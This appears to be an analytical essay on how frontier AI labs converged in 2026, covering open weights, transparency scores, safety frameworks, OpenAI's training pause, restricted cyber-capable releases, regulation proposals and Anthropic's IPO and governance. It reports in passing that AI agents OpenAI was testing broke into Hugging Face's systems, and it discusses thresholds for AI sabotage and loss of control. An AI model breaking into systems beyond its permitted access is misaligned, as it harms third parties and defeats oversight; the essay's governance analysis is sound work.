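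The safety argument for keeping weights closed is that publishing them cannot be undone. A lab that hosts its model can look for misuse, block accounts and withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. Once people have the weights, they can run the model without external safeguards and retrain it to remove the built-in ones. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for this reason. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally kept its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. Good performance seems a reason to withhold a model only if the concern is that rivals will benefit from it.

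Safety and profit are both reasons for a lab to keep the weights of its best model closed, so that decision is weak evidence of either motive. Opening weaker models is also consistent with both motives, because those models are less dangerous and compete less with what the lab sells. Better evidence would be a lab keeping an unprofitable model closed, or opening a profitable one after judging it safe.

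### Why labs publish weights

Zuckerberg argued that openness improves safety by keeping power balanced. If only one person had an AI expert at breaking into computers, nearly every system would be vulnerable, but if everyone had one, defenders could find and repair the same weaknesses. He thought the greatest danger was that leading labs would train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Customers can use Meta's closed Muse Wonder, so it does not strictly contradict this view, but they need Meta's permission, which is the kind of control he warned about in his 2024 post.

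The argument also assumes that defenders can act in time. For software, an open model may well help more people repair flaws than exploit them. Defenders are in a weaker position against biological weapons, because a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software update. Zuckerberg acknowledged that there was little precedent for judging this risk. He proposed tighter control of physical materials, faster drug approval, and a change of strategy if harmful cases began to appear, though that change would come too late for any weights already published.

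Openness has commercial benefits too. Llama gave Meta influence over the tools that outside developers built, although Nolan observed that its rivals earned more by selling access. Developers who adapt an open model also find improvements that its maker can use. And some businesses want to run models on their own machines to save money or keep their data private. This matters especially for Chinese labs, since a foreign company that would not send its data to China may still download a Chinese model.

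Whether Meta wants to sell access to its models explains its choices about open weights better than its position in the race does. A lab behind the frontier has less to lose by publishing, since customers will not pay much for a second-best model but may adopt a free one. This reasoning fits DeepSeek, and Nolan suggested that Meta's return to open weights may have been an attempt to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. It does not explain why Meta closed Muse Spark in April, when the model was weaker than its rivals at coding and agent work.

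Meta also presented its return to open weights as being in the national interest. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg wanted the United States to lower barriers for open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones. Chinese open models were strong competitors. Lambert wrote that without the models Meta and Reflection announced in October, more than 20 of them would have been better than the best Western open model. But Zuckerberg was also asking for looser rules on training data, which would save Meta money.

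The EU's AI Act offers a smaller incentive by exempting open-source models from some documentation requirements. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risks, a category meant for the most capable models, so it is more useful for something like Muse Glimmer than for a flagship.

### What the labs disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures disclosure more directly than the number of open models does. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each, only one of which is for publishing the weights. The indicators cover how a model is made, such as its data, energy use and cost (34 points); the model itself and its release (30 points); and its use, including how many people use it and how the company enforces its rules (36 points).

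Companies could submit reports on their own practices. The researchers gathered public information on six that did not, including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. They then gave the companies a chance to clarify their practices and disclose more.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
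| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The average score fell by 17 points in 2025, but the frontier labs' scores did not move closer together. Among the four labs scored in every edition (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), the gap between the highest and lowest scores went from 18 points in 2023 to 13 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. With Mistral included, the gap grew from 13 points in 2024 to 28 in 2025.

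In 2023 Meta scored highest of those four labs, followed by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and by 2025 that order had also reversed completely. Meta's score halved while its flagship model still had open weights, about four months before it launched a closed one. Closing its models therefore cannot have caused its reluctance to explain them.

Some of the fall in 2025 may come from changes to the index. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators that year, adding questions about how companies acquire data and monitor use. Companies had also raised their 2024 scores by submitting reports that revealed new information, so Mistral's score may have dropped partly because it did not submit one in 2025. But Anthropic did not submit one that year either and still scored highest of the four. Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose.

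The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety group, show more sign of convergence. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored between 12 and 54 in 2023, 41 and 60 in 2024, and 31 and 46 in 2025. Most of the narrowing came from Amazon's improvement in 2024. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a conspicuously low score but gain little from a high one. Such concern for reputation is an institutional pressure that would draw companies towards middling scores without making them open.

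The pressure is evidently weak, because IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14 in the same year. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy. Wan and colleagues attribute the wide differences mostly to how much each company values transparency. They also found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures overlapped heavily. Anthropic disclosed everything OpenAI did, with two exceptions, and more.

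## The rules labs set for releasing models

While the labs told outsiders less about how they made their models, more of them published rules for when to hold a model back. Anthropic issued the first safety framework in September 2023. By early 2026 eleven other companies had similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

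### From GPT-2 to the law

OpenAI had tried something similar in 2019, when it held back the full version of GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published the weights in four stages, from 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion. Between stages it looked for misuse and found no strong evidence of it. In August, two researchers from Brown University published a close replica of the full model, so the restriction offered very little protection in its last three months.

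OpenAI decided on each stage as it went along. Under a safety framework, a lab commits in advance to test its models for dangerous capabilities and to adopt certain safeguards if a model crosses a threshold. Those safeguards must be in place before the lab releases the model or, in severe cases, trains it further.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic credited the idea for such policies to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and hoped other companies would use its policy as a prototype. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023. In footnotes to the second edition, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it noted that two of its internal reports paralleled Anthropic's and that Meta's framework had informed its criteria for choosing which capabilities to track. Labs seldom acknowledge their borrowing so openly. Nobody had shown that such rules prevented accidents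 or attracted customers, so imitation explains their early spread better than competition does. Professional standards also contributed, since METR and the Frontier Model Forum gave safety staff at different labs a common source of ideas.

Governments then began to expect labs to publish frameworks. Google DeepMind published one in May 2024, days before an international AI summit in Seoul. At the summit, sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish theirs before the next summit, in February 2025. Meta had published its framework by April 2025, when OpenAI cited it, and xAI also adopted one. The promise had no legal force, but breaking it would have embarrassed a lab in front of governments that might later regulate it. This mild coercive pressure reached labs that were not founded to work on safety.

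California's SB 53, passed in 2025, later obliged large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The EU's code of practice sets much the same requirements for companies that use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Williams and Freund observe that both built on the labs' own frameworks. Legislators thus turned a policy that Anthropic had adopted voluntarily into an obligation for its rivals.

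The law's influence is clearest in OpenAI's treatment of persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, saying that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). OpenAI later wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices matched the Californian and European rules. This document has a category for harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference. The EU code also lists harmful manipulation among the risks for developers to assess.

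Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, so the law may make the labs' compliance documents more alike while leaving each lab free to rewrite its voluntary policy.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules compared

The table compares OpenAI's voluntary framework of April 2025 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect that July.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
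|---|---|---|
| Capabilities with thresholds | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, each rated High or Critical | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research |
| Required safeguards | At High, stronger security and, for weapons and cyberattacks, protection against misuse before release. At Critical, a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Existing protections against weapons misuse, and a public Risk Report every three to six months. Many stronger measures are recommendations for the whole industry |
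| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and an outside trust must also approve if the case depends heavily on the risks rivals already pose |
| If a rival lacks safeguards | OpenAI may relax its own, but must stay more protective than the rival | Anthropic need not follow the industry-wide recommendations |

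The thresholds differ even where the two companies fear the same thing, such as AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's Critical level is a superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a set of models that could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of progress that plausibly comes from automation. Because progress compounds, doubling the pace squares the yearly gain. If effective computing power (more hardware and better methods combined) grows 9-fold in a normal year, it would grow 81-fold instead.

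The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's measure of pace takes effect too late. At five times the normal pace, OpenAI would make 35 months of progress in the seven months before the rule applies. It could act sooner if it decided that it had a superhuman research agent, but it would be making that judgement itself. The essay adds that self-improvement was the only tracked category in which no outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5. Anthropic has also had trouble with its lower threshold, which it redefined three times between February and July 2026 and conceded "has proven difficult to operationalize".

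### Clauses on rivals' conduct

OpenAI added its clause on rivals in April 2025. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The 2023 framework had set a fixed limit, under which OpenAI would not release a model it rated above "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025).

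Anthropic broadened its exception from one version to the next. Williams and Freund recount that in 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to cases where a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In those cases, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", provided it acknowledged the overall risk and argued for regulation to the US government.

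In February 2026 Anthropic rebuilt the policy around this problem. It turned many of the stronger safeguards into industry-wide recommendations and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also dropped its promise to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. An appendix replaced the old footnote with three situations in which Anthropic would do more:

- If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can argue strongly that the model will not cause a catastrophe.
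- If all its close rivals can make such an argument, it will match their precautions, again delaying if necessary.
- If one rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay.

OpenAI starts from strict rules that it may relax, while Anthropic starts from looser ones that it may have to tighten. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far its safeguards can fall. Two labs that both kept this promise could not keep weakening each other's safeguards, because the less careful one could never cite the other as a reason to relax its rules. But a third lab with weak safeguards could lead both to lower theirs almost to its level.

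A rival's carelessness is a stronger reason to relax safeguards against misuse than against accidents. Someone who wants help with a weapon will choose the least protected model, so once one lab offers a poorly protected model, safeguards on an equally capable one achieve little. With accidents, one lab's caution reduces the overall risk even if its rival changes nothing. If two labs each run an independent 1 per cent risk of losing control of a model, the chance of at least one accident is 1.99 per cent (1 − 0.99²). If one lab stops running that risk, the chance falls to 1 per cent.

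Anthropic defended its new policy mainly by arguing that if a careful lab paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. It had made a similar case in 2023 for working at the frontier. For accidents, the case against pausing alone depends on this argument, because a lab that holds back removes its own share of the risk whatever its rivals do. Anthropic said that the situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

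### Rules on paper and in practice

Some labs may have adopted frameworks only for their reputation, a practice known as decoupling. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017) explain in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* that this works only while outsiders trust the organisation and do not look closely, so organisations that decouple tend to avoid scrutiny or try to control it. They also cite research on British public bodies, which largely complied with institutional pressure but converged much less on common practices.

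The best test of whether a lab follows its framework is a case where following it is expensive. OpenAI faced such a case in August 2026, while developing the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra.

| 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, with its largest planned run still on hold |
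| 28 August | Restarted a large training run under new security requirements |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical, the first of its models at that level |
| 3 September | Released Astra with added protections |

The first announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), came the day after OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had delayed frontier research and that monitoring its models took about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistakenly stop customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

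OpenAI accepted these setbacks during a close race, so its framework did influence its decisions. But the pause was also a response to a security accident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A lab with no framework might also have stopped training after that.

OpenAI also did less than its framework appeared to require. Its rule for a Critical model was to "halt further development" until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But OpenAI continued some work on Astra under stricter controls, and on 18 August it was still planning the update. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI nevertheless concluded that the safeguards were sufficient, and reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick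 it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A lab can also follow its rules while the rules become weaker. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) compare the labs with NASA before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had documented damage to the shuttle's seals for years, but each successful flight made the next one easier to approve. The researchers also note that labs define, run and enforce their own safety tests, much as Boeing employees did many of the safety checks on the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf. They chose cases that ended in disaster, so their evidence shows how standards can weaken but not how often this leads to disaster.

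Anthropic's revisions fit this account in part. Under the 2025 policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to show that it had reduced the resulting risks to acceptable levels. The 2026 policy dropped both the threshold and the obligation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had broken promises on which many people had based important decisions. Williams and Freund were more forgiving, pointing out that Anthropic had kept its existing protections and had weakened mainly its promises about future models. The old rules had also given the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

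Regular access for outside inspectors would help distinguish between these possibilities, but the labs have promised little of it. Anthropic commissions a review of its procedures roughly once a year. It must obtain an outside review of its reasoning about risk only if a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information, or if the outside trust asks for one. OpenAI promises independent tests of capabilities when it thinks a release warrants them and they are "available and feasible".

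### Restricted access after Mythos

Anthropic's best-known act of restraint went beyond what its thresholds required. In April 2026 the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was skilled at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software. Anthropic's 2025 policy had listed cyber operations as a capability to watch and mentioned tiered access as a possible response, but the February 2026 rewrite removed cyber operations six weeks before the company restricted the model. This is the opposite of decoupling, and a reader comparing the two companies' frameworks could not have predicted it.

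In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* examined the public evidence and found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The same month, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Unlike Anthropic, which had held back a whole model, OpenAI restricted one kind of use. After a short limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, it opened Astra to the public but reserved the most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers. Organisations in a programme called Daybreak Blue were to get access next.

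OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, but shared technology and government pressure explain the restricted releases at least as well. OpenAI's April 2025 framework already listed limiting access to trusted users as a possible safeguard, so both companies had written about the idea a year before Mythos. Their models then became dangerous in similar ways within months of each other. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reported that the US government also stepped in twice that summer to restrict or delay access, first to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then to GPT-5.6.

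### Proposals to slow down together

In mid-2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published a plan for regulating frontier AI, all within five weeks. They agreed that outsiders should test the most powerful models before release and that the United States should lead. They disagreed about who should have the final say:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency, like the one for aviation, with immediate power to block a release.
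- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a standards body that the industry would fund and the government oversee. Its reviews would start as voluntary and could become compulsory.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum, modelled on the atomic energy agency, that would certify countries as well as companies.

In September, after employees of several labs had signed a letter on pacing AI development, Amodei called for a slowdown. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call. In November Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the government block risky training. It would also make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

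Anthropic was more guarded with investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads its October prospectus to mean that it will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but that the other measures must apply across the industry. By his reading, the company's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. The proposed waiting period would slow that work.

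Supporters can defend this position as prudent coordination. If each lab would rather take precautions as long as the others do, there are two stable outcomes, in which either all of them take precautions or none does. Conditional promises can move the labs to the safer outcome, provided each can check what the others are doing. Legislation would provide those checks and remove the worry that an agreement among competitors might break antitrust law. Williams and Freund agreed that the collective problem was real, and thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about it than to leave in place a promise it would not follow.

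Critics argue that such conditions excuse each lab from acting, because each can wait for the rest. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and argued that by its own reasoning Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Some critics also doubt the labs' motives for supporting regulation. Certification would require lawyers and security staff, which large labs already have and most start-ups and open-source developers lack. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

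The labs' actions in 2026 weaken the claim that competition prevents any lab from slowing down alone. Anthropic kept its strongest model off general sale for about two months, in a quarter when its revenue more than doubled. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and its sales to businesses doubled that quarter. Both companies could evidently sustain short delays, but neither did what Amodei proposed in November, which was to keep a much stronger model out of its own research for two or three months.

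## Investors, suppliers and the move to public markets

A lab that pauses training still has to pay for the computers it has reserved. Anthropic, which raised $124 million in 2021, had signed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations by 10 November 2026, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Few companies can provide money and computers on that scale, so labs with very different charters ended up with many of the same backers.

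### Charters and owners

OpenAI changed its corporate structure first. In March 2019 it set up a company under its non-profit that could take investors' money but capped their returns. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, which has no cap on investors' returns. Its directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the power to appoint the board, while Microsoft held about 27 per cent.

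Investors had pressed for this change. Those who joined a funding round in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years, and SoftBank later disclosed that it could cut its investment to as little as $20 billion if the company missed a deadline at the end of 2025. OpenAI had also planned to end the non-profit's control of the business, but state officials resisted, and it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

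In a letter to staff that month, Altman also appealed to convention, calling the public benefit corporation the standard form for other AI labs and naming Anthropic and xAI. CNBC later reported that xAI had quietly dropped its benefit status in 2024, so his xAI example was out of date.

Anthropic had been a public benefit corporation since 2021. In 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and now elect four of its seven directors.

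After DeepMind was sold to Google, its founders spent years seeking a legal structure of the kind non-profits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended talks with DeepMind about the change. DeepMind depended on Google for funding and had little bargaining power.

xAI merged with Musk's social network X in 2025. By June 2026 it belonged to his rocket company, SpaceX, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted, and SpaceX sold shares to the public the same month.

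These labs have settled into two types, much as Powell's publishers did. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations in which a separate body chooses most or all of the board. Google DeepMind and xAI are parts of large listed companies. The likeness between OpenAI and Anthropic is partly superficial, because the OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of the company it oversees and so gains from higher profits, while Anthropic's trust does not.

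### Shared backers and suppliers

Reuters reported that OpenAI had asked investors joining its October 2024 funding round not to fund five rivals, including Anthropic and xAI. The request had little lasting effect. Fidelity and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX joined the round, and both have also invested in Anthropic and xAI.

Suppliers overlap even more. The table takes Anthropic's recent figures from its filings, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Most of the other amounts are what the companies announced at the time, and not all of that money has been paid.

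| Company | Ties to OpenAI | Ties to Anthropic | Ties to other labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | First invested in 2019; $250 billion cloud order (October 2025) | Up to $5 billion of investment (November 2025); at least $44.9 billion of computing, 2026 to 2033 | €15 million in Mistral (2024) |
| Amazon | $38 billion cloud contract (November 2025); up to $50 billion of investment (February 2026) | $8 billion of investment promised by November 2024 and about $5 billion more in April 2026; at least $110 billion of computing, 2026 to 2036 | – |
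| Google | Cloud supplier since 2025 | About $10 billion of shares under a March 2026 agreement and about $10 billion more in November; at least $121.3 billion of computing, 2026 to 2033 | Owns Google DeepMind |
| Nvidia | $30 billion of investment (February 2026) | Up to $10 billion of investment (November 2025); more shares in November 2026 | Investor in xAI and Mistral |
| AMD | Large chip order, with an option for OpenAI to buy AMD shares (October 2025) | Up to $5 billion of investment, half of it paid in November 2026 | Investor in xAI (2024) |
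| Broadcom | Custom chips (October 2025) | Leased equipment and credit for the rent; about $1 billion of shares in November 2026 | Helps design Google's AI chips |
| SpaceX | – | Up to $120.5 billion of computing, into 2029 | Owns xAI |

Most of this overlap is recent. When OpenAI and Anthropic launched $20 subscriptions in 2023, Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer and cloud supplier, while Anthropic relied on Google. Amazon announced its first investment in Anthropic about two weeks after Claude Pro went on sale. Shared owners therefore cannot explain why the two labs began selling the same product, though each was backed by a cloud company that profited when people used more computing power.

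A supplier that owns part of two rivals also has no obvious reason to want them to offer identical products. Nvidia benefits if both keep buying its chips, whether their customers are programmers or schoolchildren, so it has reason to want both to grow, however they do it.

SpaceX's AI division competes with Anthropic and also rents computers to it. Zinner reports that Anthropic's payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributed SpaceX's first profit since its listing to its AI business. From early 2027, either company can cancel the agreement on 90 days' notice, so a competitor could cut off a large block of Anthropic's capacity.

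### Fixed bills and uncertain sales

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined minimum of $276.2 billion, however much computing it uses. If it spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it owes that company the difference. It can cancel a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it or, in Microsoft's case, fails to deliver some of the capacity.

Anthropic's customers have committed to far less than Anthropic has. Kahn (2026) explained in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many customers pay by volume and can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, while its obligations for the twelve months after September were $70.7 billion. It told investors that it "must grow [its] customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

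A simple model shows how such bills affect a lab's choice of customers. Suppose a lab owes a fixed amount *K* for computing next year and has cash *C*. It expects to have *μ* left from sales after its other costs, but the true figure could be higher or lower, with a standard deviation of *σ*. Its margin of safety, measured in standard deviations, is

*z* = (*μ* + *C* − *K*) / *σ*.

If the lab owes $70 billion, holds $20 billion and expects $80 billion from sales, it expects to have $30 billion to spare. With a standard deviation of $30 billion, *z* is 1, and the lab has about a 16 per cent chance of being unable to pay (assuming a normal distribution). If it halves the standard deviation to $15 billion, *z* rises to 2 and the chance falls to about 2 per cent.

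Investors can add to *C*. Large businesses raise *μ* because they spend so much, and multi-year contracts lower *σ*. Any lab with a large enough *K* therefore has reason to seek the same kinds of investors, customers and contracts. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering businesses lower prices if they sign non-cancellable multi-year deals with a minimum spend. Anthropic is asking these customers for the same kind of commitment that it made to its suppliers.

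Fixed contracts also encourage labs to cut prices. Once a lab has paid for a block of computing capacity, serving another customer costs it very little until that capacity is used up, so almost any sale is better than leaving the machines idle. The incentive is weaker if researchers can use the spare capacity for training, as they usually can.

A large computing bill doesn't determine who a lab's customers will be. In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but the company didn't make business customers a priority until months later. Those commitments increased its need for revenue, and Anthropic's success helped it decide to seek that revenue from businesses.

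Anthropic is not short of money at present. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, and Mowshowitz observed that it still had most of the roughly $141 billion it had ever raised. However, EconoTimes puts its commitments falling due before the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion. The cash and the roughly $117 billion that Anthropic expected to keep from its share sales would cover a little over half, leaving about $200 billion to come from customers or further financing.

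### The race to sell shares

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted draft papers for a public offering, which starts the regulator's review without showing rivals the figures. OpenAI followed a week later. Such papers take months to prepare, so OpenAI cannot have begun preparing its own in response to Anthropic, though it may have hurried to file.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, passing OpenAI's for the first time. Axios pointed out that three American companies might list that year at more than $1 trillion each, which no American company had done before. The labs had a reason to race because investors had limited money for offerings this large, and the last lab to list might find less of it available.

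Some of the same banks advised both companies. Like the consulting firms in DiMaggio and Powell's theory, they probably influenced how the labs presented themselves to investors. They are less likely to have caused the decision to list, because the labs needed the capital anyway.

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and priced its shares on 18 November at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78. This valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026; AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). Trading began the next day. The shares rose to $97, but Bhuiyan (2026) reported a lower valuation of $1.3 trillion in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*.

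The accounts use different share counts. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) describes the $1.5 trillion valuation as fully diluted, meaning it includes shares that people have a right to receive but do not yet hold. That valuation implies about 18 billion shares, while Bhuiyan's figures imply about 13.4 billion. Reports of how much the offering raised also differ, for simple reasons.

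| Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $79.4 billion | New shares sold by Anthropic in the basic offering |
| $81.3 billion | The same, plus shares sold by existing holders |
| $93.5 billion | The same, plus extra shares that the banks had an option to buy |
| $119.5 billion | The same, plus $26 billion of shares sold privately to seven companies |

The last two amounts come from Anthropic's closing announcement (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called even the $81.3 billion a record, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June. SpaceX still had the higher valuation at listing, $1.77 trillion.

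All seven private buyers were chip or cloud companies: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. Zinner calculates that $12.5 billion of what the buyers paid replaced money that Google and AMD had already agreed to provide later under certain conditions. Anthropic got it sooner and without the conditions.

OpenAI put off its listing until 2027. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported that Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" in September, and *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) connected the delay to fears about AI's dangers. But *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) had already reported in June that Altman was considering the same delay in the hope of a higher valuation. Safety concerns may have strengthened the case for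 waiting, but they were probably not the original reason for it.

Delaying its listing could prove expensive for OpenAI. Pejic argues that Anthropic's listing gave investors a sober standard of comparison, and that OpenAI would now struggle to match the $1.25 trillion valuation it most recently sought from private investors. If he is right, OpenAI will need finances more like Anthropic's, with more business revenue and smaller losses, before it can list on good terms. The stock market would then push the two labs to become more alike, a pressure neither faced in 2023.

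### Votes and mission at Anthropic

Most of Anthropic's shareholders have little say in running it. The company issued one special share to a firm owned by its seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote and no right to profits. Ordinary shareholders, including the founders, have the other 49.9 per cent. The general vote elects only three of the seven directors, and the trust elects the other four.

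After the offering, Google and Amazon owned 13.4 and 14.6 per cent of Anthropic, but they have no general vote because all their shares are non-voting. The seven private buyers also held only non-voting shares. Google and Amazon still have influence through contracts that set when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner cautions that having these rights is not evidence of using them.

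Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, presents the founders' share as a familiar arrangement. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of stock, which usually leaves founders in control. By this measure Anthropic follows common practice in its industry, although its trust sets it apart.

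Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that the trust can block some company decisions as well as choose directors. But Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that it looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety. Its four current members are a global health executive, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, and they choose their own successors.

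Control of Anthropic is meant to pass to the trust as the founders leave. Their special share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the firm for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. Large American companies have mostly abandoned staggered terms in favour of annual elections.

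In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it must balance their financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This duty allows directors to sacrifice profit for the mission but does not require them to put the mission first. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so someone harmed by the company's AI cannot sue on that basis.

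Anthropic was franker about danger than most companies selling shares. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Mowshowitz nevertheless thought the filing played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Securities law gives companies strong reasons to disclose risks, because an investor who loses money may sue over a risk they left out. The warnings are therefore weaker evidence of Anthropic's priorities than its withholding of voting rights from its largest suppliers.

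### Investors' conditions and founders' choices

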